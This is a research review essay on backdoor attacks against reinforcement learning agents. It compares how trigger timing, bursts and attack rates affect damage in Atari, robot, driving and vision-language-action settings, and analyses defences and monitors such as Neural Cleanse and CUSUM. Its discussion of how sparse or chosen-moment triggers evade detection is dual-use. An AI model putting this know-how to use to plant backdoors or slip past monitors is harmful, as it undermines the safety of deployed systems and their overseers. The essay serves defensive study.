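An ablation, which removes or changes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes, could separate the effect of trigger timing from the effect of how the backdoor was planted. An experimenter would take one backdoored policy whose trigger works nearly every time and show it the same number of triggers in three ways: at the states with the highest attack values, at random steps, and continuously. Any difference in lost return would come from the timing. Repeating the test with TrojDRL's policy, poisoned at its original rate, would show whether the result depends on the planting method.

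The ablation that Cui and colleagues ran instead varies the planting and leaves the timing alone. These are some of its results for Breakout:

| Version of BadRL | Training steps poisoned | Target action taken | Return lost | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.003% | 100.00% | 84.90% | 0.47% |
| No control over actions in training | 0.003% | 87.56% | 78.77% | 0.67% |
| Hand-made trigger | 0.003% | 3.99% | 1.21% | 0.80% |
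| Hand-made trigger | 0.03% | 93.33% | 63.53% | 0.69% |

All four rows use the same rule for choosing high-value states. With a hand-made trigger and little poisoning, the trigger barely affected the policy, which lost 1.21% of its return, less than under TrojDRL. Ten times as much poisoning raised the loss to 63.53%. Good timing therefore adds almost no damage without a working backdoor. The results don't show how much timing adds once the backdoor works, because no version showed its triggers at random steps or continuously.

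Another variant, which tunes the trigger by a different criterion from BadRL's, gives some indication of how damage depends on the attack rate. In Pong, both triggers worked every time. One policy lost 59.29% of its return with triggers on 2.63% of steps, and the other lost 100% with triggers on 4.69%. The damage was nearly proportional to the number of triggers, at about 22 and 21 points of loss for each percentage point of attack rate. This makes sense in Pong, where the agent has to lose each point separately, but it would not hold for the driving agent, whose first crash ends the drive. Two policies in one game are weak evidence, and Cui and colleagues did not vary the rate on a single policy.

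### Does a sparse attack escape notice?

Cui and colleagues present low attack frequency as a form of stealth. They argue that someone who regularly inspects the observations is less likely to come across a trigger if there are few of them. In their threat model, they acknowledge that the limit on attacked steps offers no "theoretical guarantee for evading visual inspection".

This is right for spot checks. Suppose an inspector looks at 100 randomly chosen images and recognises every trigger he sees. His chance of finding nothing is 62% at an attack rate of 0.47%, 35% at 1.04%, and below 1% at 4.69%. He would therefore often miss an attack at BadRL's rate in Breakout, but not one at its rate in Pong.

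By contrast, a program that checks every image and recognises the trigger raises the alarm the first time it appears, so a lower attack rate helps only if the attacker has achieved his goal by then. If the program can't recognise the trigger, it misses even a continuous attack. Other monitors get a little evidence from each step, and for these the attack rate does affect the detection delay. Russo and Proutiere quantify this effect. The BadRL experiments include no monitor of this kind and don't measure detection at different attack rates.

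The attack value also does not account for what an observer of the game would see. The rule picks the moments when the wrong action does the most harm. A paddle that stands still as the ball drops past it is easier to notice than one that pauses while the ball is at the top of the screen, and an 85% drop in score is hard to miss afterwards.

The theory in *BadRL* is also hard to reconcile with the claim of stealth. Cui and colleagues prove that some policy takes the target action in every triggered target state and still earns the best possible return when there are no triggers. The proof assumes that each target state has a single best action and that triggered observations never occur naturally. The second assumption is common in formal work on backdoors, and it makes the result almost immediate, because the policy's rule for triggered observations can never conflict with its rule for the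 others.

The theorem's stealth guarantee is that the policy performs normally while the trigger is absent. It does not limit what a monitor can learn once a trigger appears. The triggers in these experiments were coloured patches and other patterns added to the game's image, so an ideal monitor would recognise the first one whether the attack rate was 0.47% or 100%.

### Neural Cleanse and state sanitisation

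Cui and colleagues tested two defences. One of them, Neural Cleanse, was designed for image classifiers. It examines the trained network and does not need the training data. For each possible output, it searches for a small pattern that pushes the network towards that output on many different inputs. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor.

Kiourti and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse recovered something close to their trigger in Breakout. The method failed when they trained the policy to respond to the trigger with random actions, because there was then no single output to search for. Against BadRL in Breakout, it flagged two locations on the screen, and the trigger was at neither. Cui and colleagues say this happened because they tuned the trigger in a way that makes the backdoored policy behave much like a clean one. Another possible reason is that BadRL trains its trigger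 only on selected states, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on most inputs. Kiourti and colleagues had warned in 2019 that nobody had demonstrated a defence against backdoors that work on only some inputs.

The other defence, state sanitisation, filters out whatever in each image does not fit a stock of clean ones. Vyas and colleagues also tested a filter of this type on Breakout. State sanitisation had worked against TrojDRL. In the Breakout test against BadRL, the defender had the 32,768 clean samples that the defence's inventors recommend, but the trigger still produced the target action every time and the return stayed low.

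Both defences did fail, but the failures concern the trigger, not how often the attacker uses it. Neural Cleanse examines the policy without observing any attack, so its result would be the same whether the attacker later showed the trigger once or on every step. The sanitising filter treats each observation separately, so whether it removes a trigger doesn't depend on how often the trigger appears. To find out whether BadRL's low attack rates make it harder to detect, someone would have to run a monitor that accumulates evidence over time, fix its false-alarm rate, and test it on the same trigger at several attack rates.

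## Evenly spaced triggers or one burst: the BAFFLE experiment

Before Cui and colleagues' study, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared single triggers at regular intervals with one unbroken run of triggers in *BAFFLE*. This was a version of a test that Cui and colleagues did not run, in which one backdoored policy is shown the same number of triggers in different patterns.

The policies in the BAFFLE experiment came from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset of recorded observations, actions and rewards, without letting it act in the environment. Developers use it where trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous, and they often download the dataset from someone else.

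An attacker who can edit that dataset doesn't need access to the training process. Gong and colleagues first used the data to train a policy to get the lowest return it could. They then altered 10% of the records so that a policy trained on the dataset would imitate this one whenever the trigger appeared. Without triggers, the backdoored policies lost only 3.4% of their return on average.

### Six trigger patterns on four tasks

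In three of the tasks, a simulated robot has to move forward as fast as possible. Hopper has one leg, Half-Cheetah runs on two, and Walker2D walks upright on two. The fourth task is keeping a car in its lane in the driving simulator CARLA. The trigger for the robots set three velocity readings to their median values, and the trigger for the car was a small white patch in the corner of the camera image.

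Gong and colleagues trained nine backdoored policies for each task, one per training algorithm. They showed each policy either a single trigger every 10, 20 or 50 steps, or one burst of 5, 10 or 20 steps that started at a random moment. The table gives the average fall in return. A fall of 100% would mean the policy did as badly as one trained to fail.

| Task | Every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps | Burst of 5 | Burst of 10 | Burst of 20 |
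|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 45.8% | 39.2% | 28.3% | 44.2% | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 36.2% | 23.4% | 12.9% | 10.5% | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 59.9% | 29.9% | 14.9% | 26.0% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| CARLA | 20.1% | 17.2% | 5.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% | 47.4% |

A few of these averages don't quite match the results for the individual policies. The largest discrepancy is for Hopper with a burst of 10, where the nine results average about 52%. None changes the overall pattern.

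### The same budget, spent in two ways

A robot episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so one trigger every 50 steps alters 20 observations, the same number as a burst of 20. The attack rate is 2% in both cases (the paper's introduction mistakenly gives 5%). The burst cut the return by 63.2% in Hopper, 53.9% in Half-Cheetah and 64.7% in Walker2D, compared with 28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9% for the spaced triggers.

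Drives in CARLA vary in length and average about 200 steps without an attack, so the fair comparison for the burst is a trigger every 10 steps. The burst cut the return by 47.4%, and the spaced triggers cut it by 20.1%.

In all three robot tasks, the burst of 20 did more damage than a trigger every 10 steps, which can alter 100 observations. This result is less certain because it depends on when the bursts started. Four of the Hopper policies normally earned about 3,550, but only 699 to 858 with a burst of 20. A backdoored policy acts normally until the burst begins, so if the starting steps had been spread evenly over the episode, these policies would have kept about half their return on average, even if the robot had fallen as soon as the burst began. They kept only 20% to 24%, so most of the bursts must have come early.

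An early fall lowers the return more than a late one, so part of the burst's advantage may come from its early timing. Timing probably doesn't explain the whole equal-budget result, since the first spaced triggers also come early and the robots often survived them. But if the bursts' starting steps were evenly spread, a burst could hardly cut the return by much more than half, which is close to the 45.8% and 59.9% cuts from 100 spaced triggers in Hopper and Walker2D.

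The budgets are also only nominally equal, because in the standard versions of Hopper and Walker2D the episode ends when the robot falls. A robot that falls at step 300 has received only about six of its 20 spaced triggers.

Gong and colleagues included a control that the early Atari studies lacked. They showed the trigger every 20 steps to policies without a backdoor, whose return fell by 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for the backdoored policies. They did not run this control with bursts. A burst holds three velocity readings at fixed values for up to 20 steps, which might upset a robot's balance even without a backdoor, so some of the burst's damage could have nothing to do with the backdoor.

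### Why a robot may survive one wrong action but not twenty

A control step in Hopper lasts a few thousandths of a second, so a single wrong action has little time to move the leg. The next observation is clean, and the policy starts to correct the error.

Suppose each wrong action tilts the robot by another degree, each correct action takes back half a degree, and the robot can't recover from a tilt of more than 10 degrees. If the triggers come 50 steps apart, the robot is upright again within two steps of each one. If 20 triggers come in a burst, the tilt exceeds 10 degrees on the eleventh step, and the remaining nine triggers are unnecessary.

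The triggered actions also imitate a policy that was effective at failing the task. During a burst, the agent can follow that policy for enough consecutive steps to complete a fall, while an isolated trigger produces only one such action at a time.

The table fits this explanation. In Half-Cheetah, doubling the burst from 5 to 10 steps roughly tripled the damage, from 10.5% to 31.3%, as one would expect if the robot can tolerate the first few errors. Hopper, which has to balance on one leg, lost 44.2% after only 5 steps.

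A later study provides more direct evidence of recovery. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, used the same six patterns on the same three robots, partly to find out whether a burst drives the agent into an "unrecoverable state". Their attack poisons 5% of the dataset and concentrates on the records from which the policy learns most. These are the returns of policies trained with CQL, one of the algorithms in both studies:

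| Task | No trigger | Every 50 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,941 | 1,930 | 1,377 | 33 |
| Walker2D | 3,430 | 3,176 | 3,166 | 452 |

In Walker2D, a trigger every 20 steps lowered the agent's score by 264 points and a trigger every 10 steps lowered it by 2,978, so twice as many triggers did about eleven times as much damage. This is probably because the robot needs between 10 and 20 steps to steady itself and falls if a second error comes sooner.

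Hopper's return of 33 also shows that a nominal attack rate can be misleading. The standard reward adds 1 for every step the robot stays up, so a return of 33 implies that it fell after roughly 30 steps or fewer. It probably received three or four triggers rather than 100.

### A rerun that disagrees about Half-Cheetah

Zhao and colleagues tested their own attack and BAFFLE on three robots, using policies from three training algorithms. This gives 18 comparisons, six per robot, between a trigger every 50 steps and a burst of 20. The burst did more damage in all six comparisons for Hopper and in five of the six for Walker2D. The spaced triggers did more damage in all six for Half-Cheetah.

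This contradicts the original BAFFLE results. The contrast is clearest for CQL, where both teams attacked Half-Cheetah with BAFFLE and used the same type of dataset:

| Trigger pattern | Return in the original | Return in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 4,700 | 4,695 |
| Every 10 steps | 3,048 | 2,944 |
| Every 20 steps | 4,016 | 3,814 |
| Every 50 steps | 4,348 | 4,338 |
| Burst of 5 | 4,429 | 4,640 |
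| Burst of 10 | 2,785 | 4,632 |
| Burst of 20 | 1,710 | 4,576 |

The original experiment and the rerun got similar results without triggers and with spaced triggers, which suggests that both teams planted a similar backdoor. Only the results for the longer bursts differ much. At about 4.7 points per step, the robot in the rerun lost about 25 steps' worth of reward from the burst of 20, so it was back at full speed almost as soon as the burst ended. In the original, it lost 636 steps' worth and mostly did not recover. Starting the bursts at different moments might explain the difference, but that is a guess.

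The rerun also shows how spacing can favour the attacker. The 20 isolated triggers reduced the total reward by 357 points, or nearly four steps' worth of reward per trigger. If a robot recovers from every disturbance, 20 separate ones slow it down 20 times, whereas a burst slows it down once. A burst does more damage only if the robot can't recover from it.

The damage also depends on how firmly the policy has learned the backdoor. When Zhao and colleagues raised the poisoning in their own attack from 5% to 10%, the burst again did more damage than spaced triggers. A burst of 20 triggers cut Half-Cheetah's return from 4,696 to 3,368, while triggers every 50 steps cut it to 4,294.

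### A short window or several chosen moments

An attacker who shows a trigger every 50 steps ignores what the agent is doing. An attacker who chooses critical states is harder for a burst to outperform. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared a burst with attacks on critical states, using adversarial perturbations on simulated robots. Their burst attack, SequΛ, may alter observations only in one short run of consecutive steps.

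They found such windows as effective as attacks at separate moments on the same kind of agent. In some situations, they found that attacking at scattered critical moments did not lower the return enough. This is a weaker claim for bursts than BAFFLE's, since "as effective" does not mean better, but it holds even in comparison with attackers who choose when to attack.

Krish and Rahmati also argue that a short window is more realistic. An attacker who wants to alter steps 112, 480 and 733 must be able to interfere at any point in the episode, whereas a single window requires only one brief period of access to the observations. But an attacker who aims for the most damaging window still has to know when it opens.

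### When the policy remembers the trigger

So far, each wrong action has needed its own trigger, but this changes if the policy has memory. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), an early study of trigger length, uses two simulated robots that compete, and the trigger is the opponent standing still. The victim's policy is an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, so after a short trigger it can keep taking losing actions even when the opponent moves normally again.

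The victim's win rate generally fell as the trigger got longer:

| Game | No trigger | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 40.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 47.1% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

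According to the paper, longer triggers raise "the win rate", which can't mean the victim's. The opponent didn't always benefit either. With a 50-step trigger, 95% of the human-shaped robots' races to the goal ended in a tie.

In three of the games, five steps already removed a large part of the wins, so a brief trigger kept affecting the policies after it ended. The longest triggers are weaker evidence of this memory because, in the games with human-shaped robots, a policy trained to lose did so within 40 to 63 steps on average, and a trigger of 50 or 100 steps covers most or all of such a game. The experiment also lacks a control in which a policy without a backdoor plays an opponent that pauses for equally long. This matters most in Sumo, where a game without contact counts as a tie.

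Wang and colleagues point out that a long trigger is easier to see, so memory helps an attacker stay unnoticed. *TrojanTO* (2025) extends this to policies that choose each action from a short history of observations. A single triggered observation made Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker policies repeat the attacker's chosen action for up to 15 further steps. The effect can't outlast the policy's history, which covers fewer than 20 steps. When one altered observation causes several wrong actions, the attack rate understates how long the attacker is in control.

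### Printed patches and objects in the scene

A printed trigger acts as a burst because it stays in view for many images. Huang and colleagues limited the robot's speed to 0.22 metres per second in their study of a small wheeled robot with a patch on the floor. At that speed, a patch visible over half a metre of the approach appears in at least 50 consecutive images.

The robot's response then changes the length of the burst, so the same patch in the same place can produce very different attack rates. Huang and colleagues trained separate backdoors for turning left, turning right, driving straight on and stopping. A robot that stops in front of the patch keeps it in view, so the trigger stays active. A robot that turns at about 100 degrees a second, the speed they chose for the attack, would lose sight of a patch in the middle of a 60-degree camera view after about a third of a second, or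 seven images.

The study reports success per trial and does not count triggered images. Its 83.5% success rate is therefore not comparable with the rates in the Atari studies, which count the share of triggered steps that led to the chosen action. If its reactions were independent, a policy that reacted to only one triggered image in ten would still react at least once in 50 images 99.5% of the time. The robot's reactions clearly weren't independent, because success fell to 43.4% with one fixed patch design instead of a varied set, although the robot still had many images in which to react. If it fails to respond to the first view of a patch, it will probably fail to respond to the next, nearly identical one.

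Recent work on vision-language-action policies, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, covers a wide range of durations:

- In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a slight change in the robot's starting position, so there is no visible object.
- *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) also uses the starting position, but feeds the altered joint readings to the policy at every step, whatever the robot's real position. The attack rate is 100%.
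- *FlowHijack* (2026) uses objects in the scene, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer. The trigger lasts for as long as the camera sees the object.
- *SilentDrift* (2026) shows its trigger briefly, at a critical phase of the movement.

These designs specify the trigger and when it appears, but they do not compare damage across a range of attack rates as BAFFLE does. *BadDreamer* (2026) varies duration by comparing a trigger in all four of a model's input images with one in only the last two, but it attacks a model that predicts future driving scenes, not a policy that chooses actions.

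Many of these policies also predict actions in chunks. The policy in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* outputs 50 actions at a time. If a robot carries out a whole chunk before using a new observation, one triggered observation can control as many actions as a long burst would in Hopper. *SilentDrift* relies on this effect to keep its trigger short.

### Isolated outliers and short clusters

Gong and colleagues tried three existing detection methods on BAFFLE. Two of them, which look for unusual groups among the policy's internal activations, had an average F1 score of 0.14 on the robot tasks and 0.34 on the driving task. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The third method, Neural Cleanse, identified a trigger in only two of the 36 policies. Like the defences tested against BadRL, these methods do not use the order of the observations.

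The two patterns differ considerably for a monitor that does use the order. An isolated trigger makes the robot's velocity readings jump to the trigger's values and back one step later. Twenty isolated triggers therefore produce 40 jumps, while a burst of 20 produces two. If a monitor has a 5% chance of detecting each jump, independently of the others, it detects at least one in 87% of episodes with spaced triggers but only 10% of those with a burst.

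A burst leaves a different kind of evidence because it holds the three velocity readings exactly constant for 20 steps while the position readings show that the robot is moving. Each reading is normal by itself, since the trigger uses median values, but a moving robot's velocity hardly ever stays the same for so long.

A monitor that accumulates evidence, such as CUSUM, is well suited to detecting such a cluster. Suppose every altered step adds 1 to its running total, every clean step subtracts 0.1, and the alarm sounds at 5. With a trigger every 50 steps, the total rises to 1 and returns to zero ten steps later, so the alarm never sounds. In a burst, it sounds on the fifth step.

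Whether that is soon enough depends on the robot. In BAFFLE's results, a burst of five steps reduced Half-Cheetah's return by 10.5% and a burst of 20 reduced it by 53.9%, so an alarm on the fifth step could prevent most of the damage if it stopped the attack at once. The same alarm would help Hopper less, because a five-step burst was enough to reduce its return by 44.2%.

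## One hundred triggers in a driving simulator: random and chosen moments

An experiment from November 2025 tested a backdoored policy with the same number of triggers at either random or chosen moments in Car Racing, a simple simulator where a car drives round a randomly generated track. The experimenters recorded the driving of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, then used behaviour cloning to train a second policy to copy its actions. They attacked this second policy, not the original agent.

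The question of timing also applies to the copy, because a wrong action in a bend can throw it off the track just as it would the original. The amount of damage may differ, because a cloned policy is trained only on states that its demonstrator visited and so may be worse at returning to the track from the grass than a policy that learned by trial and error.

### The entropy rule

The target action was accelerating. The experimenters added a small patch to 5% of the training images in which the demonstrator accelerated and left the recorded actions unchanged, so someone checking the data for wrong actions would find none. The copy still learned to accelerate when the patch appeared. It accelerated on 97.86% of images with a red patch, 85.07% of images with a patch of fixed random noise, and 22.33% of images without a patch.

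The attacker chose his moments by the entropy of the policy's action probabilities,

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

which is 0 if the policy is certain of one action and highest if all actions are equally likely. With Car Racing's five actions, the maximum is ln 5, or 1.61. Here are two invented cases:

| Situation | Do nothing | Steer left | Steer right | Accelerate | Brake | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
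| Sharp left bend | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Open straight | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.50 |

The attacker shows the trigger in the bend and waits on the straight. The rule requires both low entropy and a preferred action other than the target. Without the second condition, the attacker could choose a moment when the policy already accelerates with probability 0.96, where the entropy is also 0.22 and the trigger would change almost nothing. When the policy's preferred action is to steer, accelerating is a bad choice. Gymnasium's *Car Racing* documentation warns players not to accelerate and turn at the same time, because the car has powerful rear-wheel drive.

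This attacker must know the policy's output for each clean image before deciding whether to add the patch, but does not need the policy's weights or a model of the track.

Entropy, like the preference gap of 2017, measures how sure the policy is, which may differ from how much harm a mistake would do. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had already used low entropy to find critical states, to show people when they could trust a robot. They warned that a policy trained only to maximise its return may become almost deterministic, so that every state looks critical, and in practice they found action values more reliable. A cloned policy has a related problem because its certainty depends on how consistently the demonstrator acted. If the demonstrator always did the same thing on an empty straight, the cloned policy will be certain there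 too, even though a mistake would do little harm.

### The same budget at different moments

The experimenters allowed 100 triggers per drive and averaged the return over 100 drives. Standard errors are in brackets where available:

| Trigger | No attack | Random moments | Moments chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 832.74 | 794.96 | −4,731.69 (1,178.56) |
| Noise patch | 858.38 (9.31) | 841.96 (8.30) | 577.43 (16.46) |

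Triggers at random moments had very little effect. The red patch lowered the return by 4.5%. The noise patch lowered it by 1.9%, which could be due to chance. More than a fifth of random triggers probably came when the policy was about to accelerate anyway, and many of the others came when the car could easily correct the error.

Using the noise patch at chosen moments cut the return by 33%. The difference from random timing is about 14 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. This comparison, which the BadRL experiment lacked, shows that timing can matter a great deal once a backdoor works.

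A bend lasts for many frames, and the policy is likely to be certain of its steering in most of them, so the chosen triggers probably came in bursts, whereas the random ones were scattered over the drive. Some of the extra damage may come from these bursts, as in BAFFLE, so the result does not show that the choice of single steps matters this much. A test with bursts of the same lengths, started at random moments, would separate the two effects.

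### A return that the rules do not allow

The red patch's return of −4,731.69 is impossible under the simulator's standard rules. The car loses 0.1 points per frame and gains 1,000/N points the first time it reaches each of the track's N tiles. If it strays far off the track, it gets −100 for that step and the drive ends. Gymnasium also ends any drive that reaches 1,000 steps. The worst possible return is therefore about −200. Gym's *Car Racing*, the documentation for the older library that the experimenters cite, lists the same rewards.

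One guess is that the experimenters removed the limit on steps. At 0.1 points per frame, the average drive would then have lasted more than 46,000 frames. Another guess is that their program kept running after the car left the field and gave it −100 on every further step. An average of fewer than 50 such steps per drive would be enough to explain the result.

The standard error suggests that a few drives had extreme returns. With 100 drives, a standard error of 1,178.56 means a standard deviation of about 11,800. Under the standard rules, returns lie between −200 and 1,000, so the standard deviation could be at most about 600. If 82 drives had scored 800 and 18 had scored −29,900, the mean and standard error would roughly match the reported ones, and the attack would have left most drives unharmed. If those 18 drives had scored −200 instead, the mean would have been 620, about a quarter below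 the return without an attack and close to the result for the noise patch.

Other mixtures would fit too, so 620 is only an illustration. The red-patch result still suggests that chosen moments are worse for the car than random ones, since the two means are almost five standard errors apart, but we can't use it to calculate how much worse. The experimenters' summary, a degradation of "more than 100%", has the same problem.

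### From 100 triggers to an attack rate

If the limit of 1,000 steps applied, 100 triggers amount to an attack rate of at least 10%. In Gymnasium's example of a lap finished in 732 frames, the rate would be 13.7%. The average scores without an attack were 833 and 858. A lap finished within 1,000 steps scores at least 900, so some of those drives clearly did not finish the lap. If a drive ended early, the attacker may not have used all 100 triggers.

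A rate of 10% is at least twice any of BadRL's rates in the four Atari games. But if there was no limit on steps, 100 triggers in a drive of 46,000 frames would be a rate of only 0.2%. The attack rate is therefore uncertain, especially for the red patch. The experiment also used only one budget, 100 triggers, so it can't show whether 20 well-chosen ones would have done nearly as much damage.

### Certain states and surprising actions

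The paper's closing discussion recommends triggering the backdoor "in states of high uncertainty". This contradicts its method, which picks states of low entropy, where the policy is most certain. An attacker who followed this advice would show the trigger on the open straight in the example above rather than on the bend.

The experimenters did not run a monitor. They thought a human reviewer or a colour filter would notice the red patch easily and the noise patch less easily, but they tested neither claim during a drive. A monitor that checks each image separately would have the same number of altered images to find whether the triggers came at random or chosen moments.

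A monitor that watches actions might detect triggers more easily at the chosen moments. Suppose it is given a clean copy of the policy and the probability that a trigger produces acceleration, 98%. On the open straight, the clean policy accelerates with probability 0.25, so an acceleration scores ln(0.98/0.25), or about 1.4, as evidence of an attack. In the bend, it scores ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. The entropy rule therefore picks the moments when the wrong action gives such a monitor the strongest evidence. An operator who tracks returns might also notice that they have fallen by a third.

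### A price for each trigger

An attacker with a fixed budget of triggers still has to decide whether each moment is worth using one. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to make that decision. Their victims play two-player Atari games against the attacker. The attacker triggers the backdoor by doing nothing for four consecutive steps, after which the victim is supposed to do nothing for four steps as well. This requires no change to the victim's observations, because the attacker really is standing still.

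The victim learns this habit by training against an opponent its developer downloaded. The opponent occasionally performs the trigger, and if the victim responds as the attacker intended, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The victim's training then reinforces the response, even though the attacker has no access to the victim's rewards or policy.

After deployment, any opponent who knows about the backdoor can use it. At each step, the trigger network looks at the game and decides whether to start the trigger. It learns by reinforcement learning over 100,000 steps, with the reward

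R_trigger = R_opponent − p × (1 if it triggers, otherwise 0).

Here R_opponent is the opponent's ordinary reward in the game and p is the penalty. Suppose winning a point in Pong is worth 1, losing one is worth −1, and p is 0.1. A trigger that raises the opponent's chance of winning the point from 50% to 60% gains 0.2 on average, which is more than the penalty, so it is worth using. One that raises the chance to only 52% gains 0.04, so the network should wait. A higher penalty makes triggers rarer.

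The penalty is closely related to the attack budget. If a network has the highest possible value of total reward minus p times the number of triggers, no other network can get more reward with the same number of triggers or fewer. If one could, it would also have a higher value after the penalty. Training is not guaranteed to find this optimum.

Liu and colleagues measured the victim's return at several trigger proportions, meaning the share of time steps the opponent spends on trigger actions. At 5%, an opponent in a 1,000-step game performs the four-step trigger about 12 times. These are the average returns over 1,000 games for three backdoored policies with memory and, as a control, a Pong policy without a backdoor:

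| Victim | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.1 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 82.6 | 75.1 | 67.9 | 30.7 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Pong, no backdoor | 18.9 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 19.4 |

The control did slightly better when its opponent stood still more often, so the damage to the other policies comes from the backdoor. The paper's headline figure is for an opponent that spends 30% of the game on triggers, when return fell by over 80%. At 10%, return fell by 18% in Boxing, 47% in Pong and 50% in Surround.

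In Pong, the first triggers did the most damage. Raising the trigger frequency from 0% to 5% lowered the victim's score by 4.9 points, and raising it from 5% to 10% lowered the score by only another 1.7. Good timing should produce this pattern, because an attacker with few triggers uses them at the best moments and must use worse moments as he adds more.

In Boxing, by contrast, the victim lost 14.7 points when trigger use rose from 0% to 10% of the time, and another 37.2 when it rose from 10% to 20%. An opponent who used the 20% strategy in half of his games and no triggers in the rest would use triggers about 10% of the time overall and reduce the victim's average return to 56.7. The network's own 10% strategy reduced it only to 67.9, so it was not the most damaging way to use triggers at that average rate.

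Liu and colleagues did not test random triggers at the same proportions, so we don't know how much of the damage comes from timing. They did use random triggers to measure how often the backdoor worked, and the rate was 91.3% in Boxing and 48.0% in Pong. They also ran no monitor during the games, although the penalty was meant to avoid detection.

The researchers also used a learned network to time the triggers during training. The victim responded as intended more than 80% of the time during training, but after deployment the rate in Pong was 26.2%, compared with 48.0% when the training triggers were timed randomly. The network had learned to pick moments when the victim was likely to do nothing anyway, so the victim did not learn to respond to the trigger when doing so would lower its reward.

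### When waiting gains nothing

A learned attacker can also work with a fixed budget of attacks. In *STA* (2026), the attacker's network receives the driving policy's observation, the action the policy would normally take and the number of attacks left, so it can learn to save attacks for later. It selects whether to attack and which type of sensor data to alter, and earns a reward if a collision follows within a set number of steps.

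Saving triggers for later is not always useful. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained an attacker to decide when to jam a control system and compared it with one that jams continuously from the start. On two simple balancing tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, the learned attacker also started immediately. It needed 34 and 35 time steps of jamming to make 95% of episodes end in a crash, slightly more than the 30 that the continuous attacker needed on each task.

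On a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, the learned attacker typically waited one step and often split its jamming into two blocks. It needed 31 steps, and the immediate attacker needed more than 80. The advantage probably came from how the learned attacker divided up the jamming. It did not come from waiting for a weaker moment, because the quadrotor was slightly closer to balance when the attack began than at the start of the episode.

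## Detection delay and attack rate: Russo and Proutiere's analysis

Russo and Proutiere's 2021 analysis uses a formula for the shortest possible detection delay, and the effect of the attack rate follows from that formula, although the analysis does not vary the rate. The experiments on trigger timing can't show how much time an attacker gains by attacking less often, because none of them ran a monitor that adds up evidence from step to step.

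### Finding an unknown change point

Statisticians call the task of noticing an attack that starts at an unknown step quickest change detection. That step is the change point.

Russo and Proutiere judge a monitor by its average detection delay in the worst case, when the attack starts at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable clean observations. For CUSUM, this average delay is longest when the attack starts while the running total is at zero. Without an attack, the monitor must run for at least T steps on average before it raises a false alarm.

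For large T, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about

delay = ln(T) / I,

where I is the information rate. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM attains this limit as T grows. Russo and Proutiere rely on a later extension to Markov chains, in which each observation may depend on the one before.

Detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so the defender can make false alarms much rarer with a comparatively small increase in delay. If each step gives 0.1 units of evidence (I = 0.1), a monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 steps needs about 69 steps to detect the attack, and a monitor with one per million steps needs about 138. Halving I also doubles the delay, so the attacker has a strong reason to keep I low.

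### What the monitor sees when actions change

The attacker in this analysis replaces the policy's chosen action before it takes effect and leaves the observations unchanged. The monitor receives the state and the chosen action but not the replacement, so it has to detect the attack from the next state. If the driving agent chooses to go straight and the car drifts slightly to the left, the cause could be a gust of wind or an attacker. Each step's score is the same log ratio as for the coin tosses, computed from the next state's probabilities with and without the attack. I is the score's long-run average during the attack.

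Russo and Proutiere leave altered observations to future work. This omission matters because an attacker who alters observations may also alter the evidence the monitor relies on. Franzmeyer and colleagues later dealt with that case by limiting the KL divergence of whole trajectories.

Russo and Proutiere also argue that detection may be a better defence than a more robust policy. They prove an upper limit on the damage that depends on the environment but not on the policy, and conclude that a robust policy may not always exist. This argument is weak because the damage may never reach the limit. The limit is also very loose. With the discount factor of 0.95 that they use in their first experiment, it can be as high as 760 times the largest single reward, although the discounted return can't exceed 20 times that reward.

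### A warehouse and a two-dimensional system

In the first experiment, the agent manages a warehouse that holds up to 35 items. Each day it decides how many to order, and random demand averages six items a day. The attacker changes the orders. When the stock is lower than expected, either heavy demand or tampering could be the cause.

Russo and Proutiere compared three attacks that did similar damage. The first could change an order by no more than a fixed amount. The second chose its changes at random, with an approximation of the information rate limited to 0.21. The third followed a fixed rule and was penalized for the evidence it left. Over 100 simulations, CUSUM took roughly three times as long to detect the random attack as the size-limited attack. By the formula, the random attack must have given the monitor about a third as much evidence per day. With one false alarm per 1,000 days,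 an information rate of 0.21 corresponds to a delay of about 33 days.

The fixed rule gave the attacker little control over the evidence, because its long-run information rate was either about 0.56 or zero, depending on the penalty. Random changes let the attacker adjust this rate more finely, and Russo and Proutiere prove that the best attack under their limit is in general random.

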